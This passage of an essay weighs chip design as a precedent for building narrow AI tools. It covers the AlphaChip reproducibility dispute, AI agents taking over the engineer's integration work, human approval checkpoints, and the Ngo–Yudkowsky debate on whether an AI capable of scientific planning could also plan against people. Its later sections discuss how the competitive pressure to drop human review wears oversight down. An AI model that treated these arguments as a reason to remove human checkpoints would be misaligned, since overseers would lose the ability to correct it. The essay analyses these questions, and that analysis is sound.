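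Among the longer runs, one converged and another failed even though both used the same machine, netlist and *seed* (the number that starts a program's random choices). Cheng and colleagues could not identify the cause. An engineer whose run fails therefore can't tell at once whether the method is unsuitable for the block or another attempt would work.

### Computing resources

The objection about computing power was that Cheng and colleagues had used half as many GPUs as the Nature article and a twentieth as many collectors. Their updated study kept eight GPUs but used nearly ten times as many collectors as before, which was still half of Google's number. They defended this by citing a 2022 paper in which Google's researchers recommended eight GPUs and described extra collectors as a way to train faster rather than better. Cheng's group estimated that its runs would take about 2.6 times as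 long as Google's and allowed for the extra time.

A better check came from Google's own version of Ariane, its only public 7 nm test case. Google's best published run had a proxy cost of 0.787, where lower is better. The San Diego group reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained version, so it had evidently set up the program well enough to match Google on Google's test. This largely settles the objection for a block of Ariane's size.

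Cheng and colleagues compared how much computing each method used on the BlackParrot design at 45 nm, counting each GPU as ten ordinary processors, as the Nature article did. AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, the annealer 896 and Cadence's placer fewer than three. At the cloud prices they quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. Even $2,100 is little money for a commercial chip, so a company would have reason to pay it if AlphaChip produced a better layout.

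### Starting positions from a commercial tool

When Google grouped the standard cells into clusters, it used approximate cell positions from a commercial synthesis tool to even out the clusters' sizes. Critics objected that the Nature article had not disclosed this. If the positions already contained much of the solution, the RL program would deserve less credit.

The 2023 assessment seemed to support the suspicion. On Ariane, starting from the commercial tool's positions made the final wires up to 10% shorter than starting with every cell at the same point. Goldie and colleagues called the test contrived, because stacking the cells on one spot spoils the clusters. They also said the RL program never receives the starting positions.

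Their own test left out the commercial positions on one block of Google's sixth-generation TPU. The wirelength was 5,133 without them and 5,176 with them, and the timing was nearly the same. A reader commenting on *Updates Spark Uproar* objected that the block was only about 24% full and much smaller than those in the Nature article, which had 4 to 12 times as much wire. The commercial positions might make a difference on a crowded block even if they make little on an easy one.

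Cheng and colleagues repeated their test with newer code, longer training and the 7 nm version of Ariane:

| Starting positions | Routed wire (m) | Sum of timing misses (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| From the commercial tool | 1.026 | 184 |
| All cells at the centre | 0.985 | 79 |
| All cells at the lower left | 0.952 | 113 |
| All cells at the upper right | 0.993 | 83 |
| None | 0.975 | 82 |

The commercial tool's positions gave the worst result on both measures. Random variation between runs could account for much of the difference, so this doesn't show that the positions do harm. But the earlier benefit did not reappear, and the critics' data now support Google's view that the method doesn't depend on those positions. The positions may still have helped on the larger blocks in the Nature article.

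### Old and modern processes

At 7 nm, a factory may have to print one layer of wires in several steps, because the lines are too close together to print at once. Goldie and colleagues argued that this makes wires crowded at lower densities than on older processes, so the 45 nm and 12 nm tests were unfair. They thought the weights in the proxy cost might need adjusting for those processes, as Google's engineers had advised.

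Cheng and colleagues added two kinds of 7 nm test. They converted Google's public version of Ariane into a format other placers could read, and made larger versions with two and four copies of it. These files lack the information needed for a full timing analysis, so the group also laid out its three designs with ASAP7, a research imitation of a 7 nm process, and took those through routing.

They also strengthened the annealer with *go with the winners*, a 1994 method that concentrates the search on promising layouts. Eighty annealers start with different seeds. Nine times during the run, the program stops them, picks the eight with the best proxy costs and copies each of their layouts to ten annealers, which continue separately. On the three 45 nm tests, the strengthened annealer improved the proxy cost by an average of 9% over the 2023 annealer while using a quarter of the computing resources.

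The table gives the results on the research process after full routing. Each entry lists the routed wire length in metres, then the total timing misses in nanoseconds. Lower is better for both.

| Placer | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 1.01 / 105 | 8.88 / 1,449 | 27.2 / 629 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 / 141 | 7.27 / 425 | 26.9 / 941 |
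| RePlAce (2024 version) | 0.92 / 124 | 6.72 / 590 | 26.2 / 820 |
| Cadence's macro placer | 0.84 / 146 | 6.10 / 240 | 23.3 / 225 |
| Human experts | 1.18 / 82 | 6.52 / 357 | 24.6 / 193 |

AlphaChip was competitive on timing for Ariane and did better than annealing on MemPool Group. On BlackParrot, it had the longest wires and by far the worst timing. Cadence's placer had the shortest wires on all three chips and took between two minutes and a little over an hour. The human experts came from IBM, ETH Zurich and the San Diego group, and spent less than 12 hours on each design. The two larger chips were each tested on three processes, and the experts beat AlphaChip on every final measure in five of those six tests.

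The comparison with annealing was more even. Annealing had shorter wires in seven of the nine combinations of chip and process, while AlphaChip had the smaller sum of timing misses in most of the nine. These results show that AlphaChip's difficulties aren't confined to old processes. They don't test Google's advice about the weights, because the group used the same weights for every process.

Google objected that commercial tools had improved since 2020 and might have copied its method. To test this, Cheng and colleagues ran Cadence's 2019 version on the 7 nm Ariane. Its layout used 0.88 metres of wire, 13% less than AlphaChip's, although its timing misses added up to slightly more. So a commercial tool could already compete with AlphaChip on this design before Google published its method.

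### What the new tests leave open

Google says it has used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros. The nearest public equivalent is a four-copy version of Ariane with 532 macros. AlphaChip failed on it when trained from scratch. The pre-trained version succeeded, but it took 189 hours and its layout needed 14% more wire than the one the annealer produced in ten hours. AlphaChip's disadvantage was slightly larger on a single copy, however, so the test is not evidence that annealing's advantage grows with block size. Cheng and colleagues list whether the method scales as an open question.

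The San Diego group also couldn't reproduce pre-training reliably. It made variants of MemPool Group by flipping the design and shifting its connection points. At 45 nm, pre-training converged with three or four variants but failed with five or seven, and at 12 nm it failed in every case. Yet Google pre-trained on 20 different blocks. The difference could come from the amount of computing, the choice of blocks or some part of Google's practice missing from its instructions. On each of the Ariane designs, the group's own pre-trained version had a worse proxy cost than Google's.

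Google now recommends placing the clusters with DREAMPlace, an analytical placer, instead of the program from 2021. Cheng and colleagues left this combination out of their main tests because they wanted to judge the claims in the Nature article. They tested it separately, but the journal's reviewers advised them to omit the results, so they put them online. The published comparison therefore covers the original method, not the version Google now recommends.

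A single run can also give a misleading ranking. Over ten seeds on the 7 nm Ariane, the annealer's total timing misses ranged from 37 to 141 ns and averaged 94. The table above shows the worst of those runs, but an average one would have beaten the pre-trained AlphaChip's 105 ns. Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip nine times from scratch, with results from 60 to 355 ns and an average of 160. They did not do repeated runs of the pre-trained version, so nobody knows how much luck affected its result.

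Some of this variation comes from the proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues took 30 good layouts of the same chip and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their rankings on the final measures. In a random pair, the layout with the better proxy cost had shorter wires about 70% of the time, but a smaller sum of timing misses only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Goldie and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of this test because it excluded poor layouts, which makes any relationship look weaker. They also pointed out that machine learning often works with loosely related scores. Both points are fair, but a placer still has to choose among the good layouts it has found, and the proxy helped very little with timing at that stage.

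### Checking a layout and ranking a tool

Engineers can accept an AlphaChip layout without taking a side in this dispute, because none of the sign-off checks depends on who or what placed the macros. If the layout fails, they can use another one.

Ranking the tool is harder because it depends on the layouts other tools would have produced, so knowing that a layout is legal doesn't help. Someone has to run each tool on the same blocks, with suitable settings and a fair budget, and repeat the runs to allow for luck. The ranking may also change with the kind of block, as it did between Ariane and BlackParrot.

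Trade secrecy blocked parts of the comparison. Google did not release its TPU netlists, and software vendors' licences stopped it from publishing its blind-test measurements. The San Diego group could publish its 12 nm results only as relative figures, to protect the factory's data. Goldie and colleagues complained that they had asked more than ten times for the netlists behind the group's 45 nm results. Since late 2022, Cadence and Synopsys have allowed researchers to publish more of the scripts that run their tools. Cheng and colleagues released their scripts, and other researchers have reproduced their annealing results.

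Secrecy was less of an obstacle within Google, which had its own netlists, licences for the commercial tools and experts who could judge the layouts. An integrator who controls all the data can rank tools privately, as Google tried to do with its blind test. Problems arise when other groups have to decide whether to adopt a tool, or when the people ranking it have a stake in the result.

People who hope to end the acute risk period with narrow tools can catch a tool's bad work by checking its outputs, but that won't show them which tools are worth their time. Specialists still disagree about one tool for one design step more than five years after the Nature article, even though their field has precise measures of success. Yudkowsky expects the whole project to have two years at most. A group could avoid choosing one tool by using several and keeping the best result for each block, which is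 practical when a run takes hours and a program can score the result.

### An experiment that could settle it

Madden proposes that Google run AlphaChip on public benchmarks and publish the results. Google's researchers reply that they have already published results for Ariane and, in a 2021 paper, for a set of chips from a 2015 contest, and that anyone can use their code. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the claims in the Nature article.

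Public benchmarks alone can't settle Google's claim that the method works best on blocks like those it was pre-trained on. A decisive test would need an organisation that both sides trust, with confidential access to recent TPU blocks that Google had not used for pre-training. It could choose 20 such blocks, including some with more than 500 macros, and add the public 7 nm designs so that others could repeat part of the work.

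Supporters of each method would choose the version to be tested. Google would supply its current AlphaChip, the San Diego group its annealer, and the vendors their best settings. Human experts would also take part. Every method would get the same deadline and several seeds, and the organisers would record how much computing each one used. One commercial program would finish all the layouts, and judges who didn't know which method had produced each layout would compare timing, power and area after routing. The organisers could publish the results as percentages to protect Google's designs.

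Twenty blocks would be enough to detect a clear difference. If two tools were equally good and never tied, a given tool would have about a 2% chance of winning at least 15 of the 20. By the same calculation, Google's 13 wins and 4 losses against one commercial placer in its blind test were unlikely to be luck, though nobody outside the company can examine the settings.

If AlphaChip won on the TPU blocks and lost on the public designs, the most likely explanation would be that training on similar blocks gives it an advantage that outsiders can't reproduce. If the annealer won on both, the baselines in the Nature article were too weak to support its claim. A narrow win for AlphaChip that took several thousand times as much computation as a commercial placer could still be worthwhile for a chip that a company makes in large numbers, because every copy would use slightly less power.

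## Are AI agents replacing the human integrator?

Google's floorplanner took over one step of layout and left people to run the rest. Other projects have tried to automate the integrator's own job between the steps, which is to read a report, decide what went wrong and choose what to run next. If software can do that job, the second premise of the argument from chip design, that people produce chips by joining tools, may describe only one period in the industry's history.

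### A layout in 24 hours

In 2018, the US military's research agency, DARPA, launched the Intelligent Design of Electronic Assets (IDEA) programme. DARPA wanted software that could turn a circuit description into a finished layout within 24 hours without human involvement, so that people untrained in layout could produce one. Andrew Kahng, whose San Diego group later tested AlphaChip, led the development of OpenROAD under this programme.

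OpenROAD met the target in a limited sense. Its 600 or more tape-outs on old processes show that factories accept its layouts, but the 24-hour target covers time and labour, not quality. The skilled engineers who designed Basilisk, the chip with several million gates described earlier, improved the open tools and their scripts. They reported a clock 2.3 times as fast as the unimproved flow had reached on the same 130 nm process, though some of that gain came from synthesis, which a separate program handles.

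The unattended flow also follows a fixed sequence of steps. If the accumulator misses 350 MHz after routing, OpenROAD can resize cells and add buffers, but it won't split the addition across two clock cycles or check whether the block needs to run at 350 MHz.

### Learning which settings to use

Synthesis and layout programs have many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells and how much effort to spend on timing. Ten settings with three values each give 59,049 combinations. If one run took ten hours, trying them all one after another would take 67 years, so engineers relied on experience to pick a few.

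Synopsys launched DSO.ai, a reinforcement-learning product, in March 2020 to automate this choice. According to Tom's Hardware, it learns from earlier optimizations. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that by 2024 Synopsys and Cadence had announced hundreds of chip designs completed with their AI-enhanced tools. That figure measures adoption, but nobody outside the companies knows how much the tools improved the chips.

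People kept most of the integrator's work. They wrote the design, set the constraints and targets, ran the individual tools and decided what to do when no combination of settings was good enough.

### How an agent runs the tools

The newer systems use language models, which can read a report and rewrite RTL as well as change settings. Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to make the accumulator run at 350 MHz without changing its behaviour. The work could go like this:

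1. The model reads the RTL and the timing report, and finds that the carry takes too long.
2. It proposes a different adder, which works out the carries in advance.
3. A synthesis program builds the netlist, a timing program measures the slack, and an equivalence checker compares the new circuit with the old one.
4. If any of them reports a failure, the model reads the report and tries something else.
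5. An engineer reviews a version that has passed every check.

Splitting the addition across two ticks would also reach 350 MHz, but the equivalence checker would reject it because the total would arrive one tick late. The rejection would be correct under the engineer's instruction, but it might still be a mistake for the chip if the blocks that read the total could easily wait. Someone who knows those blocks has to decide whether to relax the instruction.

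Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three companies that dominate design software, all build their agents around a loop in which a model makes a proposal and an older, deterministic program tests it by applying fixed rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). People approve the result at set points. Anand Thiruvengadam, who manages products at Synopsys, said that "the crucial approval checkpoints are still going to be human-driven."

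The older checks still work here because they don't depend on who wrote the circuit, but they give less protection when the agent also writes the testbench.

### What the software companies claim

Cadence said in June 2026 that its ChipStack agent had reached Level 5, the top of the company's own scale of autonomy. Rob Knoth, who works on strategy there, described the demonstration to Tom's Hardware more narrowly, as "bounded Level 5 in one domain", and put most of the technology at Level 4. Siemens doesn't number its levels. The companies' figures for speed are just as hard to compare:

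| Company | Claimed gain | Baseline | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | RTL validation over 40 times as fast | A typical five-week loop | Not stated |
| Altera, a Cadence customer | About tenfold in verification effort, in some areas | Earlier practice | Altera |
| Synopsys | Specification to verified RTL twice as fast, up to five times in some cases | Four to six months of a team's work | Synopsys |
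| Synopsys | Validated RTL up to 50 times as fast, with 20% more coverage | Its own flow without agents | Synopsys |
| Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer | 10% to 30% more productive at generating RTL | Earlier practice | Fujitsu |
| Siemens | Measuring a cell library over 10 times as fast | Earlier practice | Siemens |

Every figure comes from a company that sells the agent or from one of its customers. The figures in the two Synopsys rows differ by a factor of ten or more because they measure different things. The smaller figure is probably more useful to a customer planning a whole project, since that measurement starts from the specification and compares the result with a team's work over months.

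Speeding up one step also has a smaller effect on the whole project when the other steps take as long as before. Suppose a 78-week project includes six five-week validation loops. If each loop took less than a day, about 40 times as fast, the project would still need about 49 weeks, making it only 1.6 times as fast. The same applies to debugging, which Synopsys says takes 25% to 40% less time in early results. Verification engineers spent 47% of their time debugging in 2024, so this would free 12% to 19% of their total time.

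Most of the measured gains in the table concern RTL rather than layout, because a simulation can return a clear pass or fail quickly, while Knoth said that some layout tools run for days to weeks. In November 2026, the foundry TSMC presented a kit that gives agents information about its manufacturing processes. The newest process it covers has 3.6 times as many design rules as TSMC's 5 nm generation, whereas Conway's rules fit on two pages. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026) reports that an agent with this kit can prepare layout scripts that used to take engineers weeks. TSMC has not published any measured gains or shown a flow that goes from an architecture to tape-out without people.

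### Jalapeño

Among finished chips, the best evidence comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first processor for running AI models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped the team go from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, says this used to normally take 18 months to two years.

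How much time OpenAI saved depends on when the count starts. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) dates the first RTL to February 2025, the tape-out to November and the first chips to May 2026, so the nine months to tape-out leave out the architectural work before the code. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. OpenAI cut Ho's older norm by at least half if that norm also starts with the first RTL, but by two to eight months if it starts with the hiring of a team. Epiphany-V, a much simpler chip, took about ten months without any language models.

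OpenAI's Jalapeño team averaged fewer than 100 people and took under 20 months to go from the initial architecture to the first chip, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). That is less than 170 person-years, compared with as many as 8,000 for NVIDIA's Xavier. The comparison may understate the labor Jalapeño required, because Broadcom, an established chip company, did much of the physical design and handled manufacturing, and its engineers may not be in the count.

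Besides using AI, engineers saved labour by writing more than half of the processor's core in XLS, an open-source system that Google started. XLS lets people describe hardware in something close to ordinary programming code, which a conventional program translates into Verilog. Language models work well with such code, but XLS would have shortened the work even without them.

At a conference in August 2026, OpenAI reported that AI-assisted designs improved on human baselines by 56% for one multiplier, 21% for a block that multiplies and adds low-precision numbers, and 10% for an accumulator. The matrix unit shrank by 10% and the SIMD unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, by 8%. OpenAI later estimated savings in cell area of 10% for the matrix unit and 13% for the vector unit, apparently the same as the SIMD unit. The team made these measurements itself, against its own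 earlier designs. A team with more time, or more experience with that type of circuit, might have started from a better baseline.

One multiplier used about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Changing the timing makes a rewrite harder to check, because the surrounding blocks must be able to use the earlier result.

The first chips worked, which shows that the circuits were correct enough to run. Shan and colleagues ran their own speed benchmark on Jalapeño in OpenAI's labs and found that it beat every NVIDIA, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several open models. Their tests are independent evidence about the processor, but they don't isolate the contribution of AI, since people designed the architecture and it might account for most of the advantage. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* also reports a second version of the silicon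 with up to 25% better performance per watt than the first.

Ho told the same outlet, "We didn't replace our engineers". He said they had become far more productive, and repeatedly stressed the importance of talented people who could guide the models.

### Improving someone else's design

OpenAI's work with AMD has a tougher baseline, because AMD's engineers had already optimized the circuits heavily. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on blocks of AMD's leading graphics processor. OpenAI's model rewrote the RTL, and Synopsys tools checked that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour. AMD put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacture. It also verified gains of less than 10% on important blocks of its next general-purpose processor.

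AMD's decision to manufacture the changes is better evidence than a vendor's percentage, but the account still comes from OpenAI, and the "up to" figure is the best case. AMD's engineers also did substantial work, since they had designed the processor and its blocks and had to decide which rewrites to adopt.

OpenAI tested its models separately on two small open processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, a model received the RTL and had to make the processor complete more instructions per second. In the other, it wrote a new core from written requirements. OpenAI calculated instructions per second by multiplying instructions per clock tick by an estimated clock speed. For example, a redesign that slows the clock from 200 MHz to 150 MHz but raises instructions per tick from 0.5 to 0.8 is still an improvement, from 100 million to 120 million instructions per second.

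Any design that failed the simulation checks, or took up more than 16 times the original area, scored zero. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the five models, had the highest average on both processors for a similar budget. All five did better when they wrote a core from scratch than when they improved the old one.

This last result is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI points out that a new core could leave out features of the original that don't help the score, such as performance counters. The area limit was also very loose, and the speed estimate came from a synthesis program, before the wire lengths were known. OpenAI assigned the top score to the best design it had observed, so the test compares models with one another, not with an engineer who had the same task and the same freedom to drop features.

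### Redwood and the value of a projection

Architect Labs gave AI more of the work than OpenAI did. In August 2026, it announced Redwood, a processor for AI workloads. Two human architects defined the specification, and the company says its system then wrote and verified the RTL and produced the firmware on its own, all in under two weeks.

Tom's Hardware notes that Redwood has run only on an FPGA. Running a model with more than a billion parameters on the FPGA shows that the logic works at least on that task, but gives little evidence about a dedicated chip. Architect Labs hasn't taped Redwood out, so its claim of 3.4 times the performance per watt of an NVIDIA module rests on a projected layout for an 8 nm process.

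Projections of this kind can be far off. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* describes a design that should run at 1 GHz on 15 watts but manages only 800 MHz on 20 watts once engineers account for wires and clock distribution. That is 40% less performance per watt, and an error of that size would reduce Redwood's advantage from 3.4 to about 2.

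Cognichip, which sells models for chip design, similarly says that its system and one engineer took 10 days to produce checked RTL that would have taken a conventional team about 20 weeks. The unnamed customer had already written a 55-page specification, which probably contained much of the integrator's judgement, as the specification for Redwood did. Cognichip's system doesn't do placement or routing, and the company hasn't disclosed how complex the design was.

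### Training a model to be the tool's user

On 30 September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a model they will train specifically to operate Synopsys software (Synopsys, 2026). Existing agents mostly connect a general model to the tools. The companies want GPT-Synopsys to run the tools as expert engineers do, interpret the output and use it to improve a design. According to Synopsys, engineers will delegate objectives such as meeting the timing target, and agents will iterate until they can give an engineer verified results to review.

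The companies didn't announce a price or a release date, name the customers who are trying it, or publish terms on who would own the designs it produces. The agreement is only a plan, but it shows that the companies expect to automate next the engineer's knowledge of how a particular program responds to its settings. Layout engineers spend years learning this, and it is a large part of what makes them valuable.

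### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, predicted this direction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was responding to the proposal that people could stay safe by building AI that only gives information and leaves every action to them. He argued that such tools would lose to agents, which are cheaper and faster because they can act without waiting for a person. He also argued that agents can learn better, because they can choose their own experiments, decide what to compute and look up what they need.

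Chip design illustrates the first reason. Suppose a simulation takes 10 minutes and an engineer reads the result three hours later on average, counting nights and meetings. That allows seven or eight rounds a day. An agent that reads the result in five minutes can do 96. For a layout run that takes 48 hours, the engineer's three-hour delay is only 6% of the total, so removing it saves little time. This may be the main reason the largest claims concern simulation and RTL.

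The evidence for the second reason is weaker but supports the same conclusion. DSO.ai already chose its own trials and learned from them. An agent that also edits the RTL can run experiments that aren't in any list of settings, and GPT-Synopsys is meant to learn from using the tools.

Gwern's argument depends on agents being cheap enough. Each round costs money for the model, the software licence, the computers and the engineer who reviews the result. In 2026, an NVIDIA executive and Uber's chief technology officer both said that AI was costing more than human workers, according to Tom's Hardware. A company has no reason to replace an engineer who does a task for less, unless it is willing to pay more to reach the market sooner.

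### Why people keep the final decisions

People are likely to stay involved longest at tape-out, because human review adds relatively little delay there. Jalapeño's first chips arrived about six months after tape-out, so a week of review would have added roughly 4% to the wait. Skipping that review would save little time and put an expensive set of photomasks at risk.

Companies do leave such decisions to people. Tymeline, a start-up in Austin, sells agents that track deadlines between a chip project's teams and suppliers. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* (2026) reports that these agents are not allowed to approve a tape-out, authorize another manufacturing run, sign off on a customer's acceptance tests or move people between teams. ChipAgents, whose software the Japanese chipmaker Renesas is adopting more widely, says engineers keep control of objectives and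 critical decisions. Synopsys told Tom's Hardware that "human engineers will and must always be in the loop."

Synopsys sells to engineering departments, so it has a commercial reason to say "always". Tymeline's plan is more flexible. Its customers first let an agent observe, then recommend, and later act within limits that a person approves. A company that works this way will give the agent more authority whenever its record justifies it, except over the few decisions the company has reserved for people in advance.

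A better reason to expect people to stay, at least for a while, is that somebody has to decide what the chip is for and whether a check that passed was the right check. A deterministic program can't look up either answer. But people's judgement on these questions may get worse. Engineers learned it by reading reports, fixing timing misses and seeing which shortcuts failed later, and agents are taking over that work. Approvals from people who have never done it are less reliable than approvals from engineers who have.

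### What this does to the second premise

Until about 2025, people joined narrow tools to design the chips that made the industry's record, and none of those tools could have done the whole job. By late 2026, models were doing some of the joining, mainly between the written specification and the checked RTL, while people still handled the work before and after that. People may have been needed as integrators only until a program could read a report and decide what to do next.

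A group that relied on human integration for safety, and so kept people in every loop, would work more slowly than a rival that didn't, perhaps ten times more slowly where the checks are quick. It could lose much of the short lead that Yudkowsky expects the first group to have.

The agents also bring general-purpose AI into chip design. The models that OpenAI used late in the Jalapeño project were precursors of GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose model, and Cadence's agent runs on general models from other companies. Unlike a placer, such a model can write software and reason about much more than circuits. A company can restrict which programs the model may run and which results it may approve, but the hope of a weak pivotal act depended on the AI having limited abilities, rather than limited permissions.

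## Would the same arrangement work beyond chips?

The people who designed chips with narrow tools worked under unusually good conditions. Their gates turned slightly wrong voltages back into a clean 0 or 1. They could simulate a block accurately and cheaply before anyone made it. The factory promised to make any layout that obeyed its rules. Programs could check exactly whether a design had certain properties, such as whether two circuits always give the same outputs. If the first chips failed, the company could usually pay to correct the design and make them again. And for decades, customers' spending on better chips funded better tools.

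Anyone who takes chips as a precedent for another field has to check whether that field meets these six conditions. Without a dependable factory or parts that tolerate small errors, the arrangement might not work at all. With too little money or too few chances to try again, it would be slower and riskier. Engineers created some of the conditions, as Conway did when she cut 40 pages of design rules to two. A field that lacks a condition today may meet it later, but a group with at most two years can't wait as long as the chip industry did.

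### Machines made of molecules

When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated pivotal acts in 2021, Yudkowsky's example of burning every GPU involved microscopic machines that copy themselves and operate in the open air. In the route they discussed, protein machinery would build a tiny factory, which would then build the final machines.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which cells use 20 common kinds, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Companies sell DNA with whatever sequence a customer orders, and laboratories can put that DNA into bacteria, which then make the protein it encodes. The final machines would probably need materials stiffer than protein, with strong chemical bonds running through each part, as in diamond. Nobody has built such a machine, or a tool that could build one.

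| Condition | Chips | Designed proteins | Self-copying molecular machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors disappear | At every gate | In the sequence, but not in the folded shape | Perhaps, if the parts are stiff enough |
| Accurate, cheap simulation | For gates and blocks | Good for shape, weak for motion and reaction speed | Only for small pieces |
| A factory with dependable rules | Foundries | Bacteria make most chains, which may not fold | None |
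| Exact questions for a checker | Do two circuits always agree? | Does the protein stick to its target? | No full specification exists |
| Second tries | After months, at great cost | After weeks, cheaply | In a sealed laboratory only |
| Decades of paid improvement | Yes | Yes, largely from medicine | Almost none |

A protein's sequence is digital, like a netlist, but its shape isn't. The shape depends on many weak forces that nearly cancel out. Changing one amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, can cause sickle cell disease by making the molecules stick together in fibres. No later stage restores a protein's shape the way the next gate in a chip restores a voltage that has drifted.

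Heat also shakes the parts of a molecular machine. The typical size of the movement is

```
displacement = square root of (thermal energy / stiffness)
```

At room temperature, the thermal energy is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, enough to make a soft arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre wobble by about 0.2 nanometres. That is more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, so the arm can't reliably put an atom in its place. An arm 100 times as stiff wobbles by 0.02 nanometres. Stiff machines might therefore have a margin for error like the one that makes logic gates reliable, but engineers would have to start with softer protein machines, which lack that margin.

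Simulation is harder too. A program that follows every atom usually advances about two femtoseconds at a time, so a millisecond of motion takes 500 billion steps. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, avoided simulating this motion by learning from protein shapes that laboratories had already measured. It predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments do. It did not predict how they move or how fast they drive a reaction, which a machine designer would also need to know.

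Narrow tools have still changed protein design. David Baker's group at the University of Washington used a program called RFdiffusion to design binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target, and reported in 2023 that about 19% of them worked. BindCraft is another such program, and its developers reported in 2025 that 10% to 100% of their designs worked, depending on the target.

Suppose a machine needs ten different parts and each design works 19% of the time. The chance that all ten work at the first attempt is about one in 16 million. If engineers can test each part alone, they need about 5.3 attempts per part on average, or 53 in total. Simon's thief gets the same advantage from a safe whose dials each click at the correct setting. The advantage disappears if a part works only when the others are in place.

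In 2022, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine that uses a particle designed with the help of a computer. The particle assembles itself from 120 protein molecules of only two kinds, so its size comes from repeated parts, as Epiphany-V's does. The vaccine shows that people can join narrow tools into a working molecular product, but the particle is far simpler than a factory because it only has to hold its shape and display pieces of the virus.

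For self-copying machines, the largest gap is the lack of a factory. A chip design company sends its layout to a foundry that already exists and has established design rules. Engineers of self-copying machines would have to design the foundry too, before anyone had written reliable rules for it. More blueprints would not help much, because people can already draw molecular gears that nobody can make.

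One suggestion is to ask an AI for design tools instead of designs. It would write a fast simulator of atoms, which human engineers would use to design the machines. They could compare its results for small pieces with those of slower, well-established physics methods, and check that it obeys laws such as the conservation of energy. This is close to the way chip engineers work. But suppose the simulator's error per atom is 1% of the thermal energy. On a test piece of 100 atoms, the total error is at most one unit of thermal energy. On a machine of 10,000 atoms, it is about one unit if the errors are random, but 100 units if they all have the same sign. A typical protein's folded shape is only 10 to 20 units more stable than its unfolded state, so a simulator could pass every small test and still be wrong about the machine.

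### Could a designer of molecular machines stay narrow?

Even if people could supply the missing conditions, the tools might have to become dangerous to do their part. Most of the 2021 debate was about this. In its first conversation, Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo, an AI researcher, that a "shallow" system might be enough if saving the world only took a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. Such a system would have memorised a vast number of patterns by practising, and would search very deeply without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure it would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

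Ngo wanted to extend this arrangement to science. Yudkowsky replied that science differs from theorem-proving because a program can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. He added that scientists have to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments that distinguish between them. He agreed that an AI which only studied data from experiments it had not influenced would avoid some of the danger, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that kind of analysis.

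He compared the problem to building an AI that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. The two skills overlap so much that training for one produces the other. In the same way, he expected an AI good enough at hard scientific planning to be close to being good at planning against people. He said people would not get a narrow version by default and probably wouldn't have time to work out how to build one, though he did not call it impossible.

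In the second conversation, Ngo asked about a system that writes plans down for people to read instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky answered that if a superintelligence designs molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person reads it and retypes it into an email. He cared about the work that went into finding the plan, because whatever finds a plan too hard for people to find has to be powerful.

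He is right about the typist, but an engineer does more. Chip engineers don't read the netlists they approve either, but they wrote the RTL that the equivalence checker compares those netlists against. People can therefore add safety if they specify what they want and can test for it, which is much easier for an adder than for a plan to change the world.

Later in that conversation, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI could build molecular machines "the way that a beaver solves building dams", with specialized skills but no general ability to learn. He doubted it, because animals lack many useful skills that people have. For example, no animal smelts iron to make itself better claws. He admitted that animals are an unreliable guide to AI, since computers play chess and no animal does.

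Ngo replied that some things, such as a spinning wheel, are easy for a human engineer but very hard for evolution. He suggested that animals with a little human help might go much further than animals alone, and that people might take less general AIs much further by filling gaps in their abilities. This is the exchange's clearest statement of the hope that chip design seems to support. Yudkowsky's next message did not address human help. He asked again whether an AI could be good *only* at designing such machines, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default".

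Chip design supports Ngo on this point. Yudkowsky's later messages contain a possible answer. He suspected that a pivotal act would take someone noticeably better than a human at molecular engineering, and said that otherwise he would be gathering the smartest people to do it directly. But the smartest people of 1970 could not have designed Epiphany-V, because they had no synthesis programs or cell libraries. They would have failed for lack of tools, and perhaps the same is true of molecular engineers now. The precedent can't show that the right tools would arrive in months.

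Ngo also asked how designing a molecular computer differs from predicting how a protein folds. Yudkowsky said his view might depend on the answer. If the two problems were the same in kind, people could perhaps "safely go do that using AlphaFold 3", which did not yet exist, and it would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. He did not believe they were. Google DeepMind released a real AlphaFold 3 in 2024, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules. It helps designers but does not plan a factory, so it doesn't settle whether the two problems are the same in kind.

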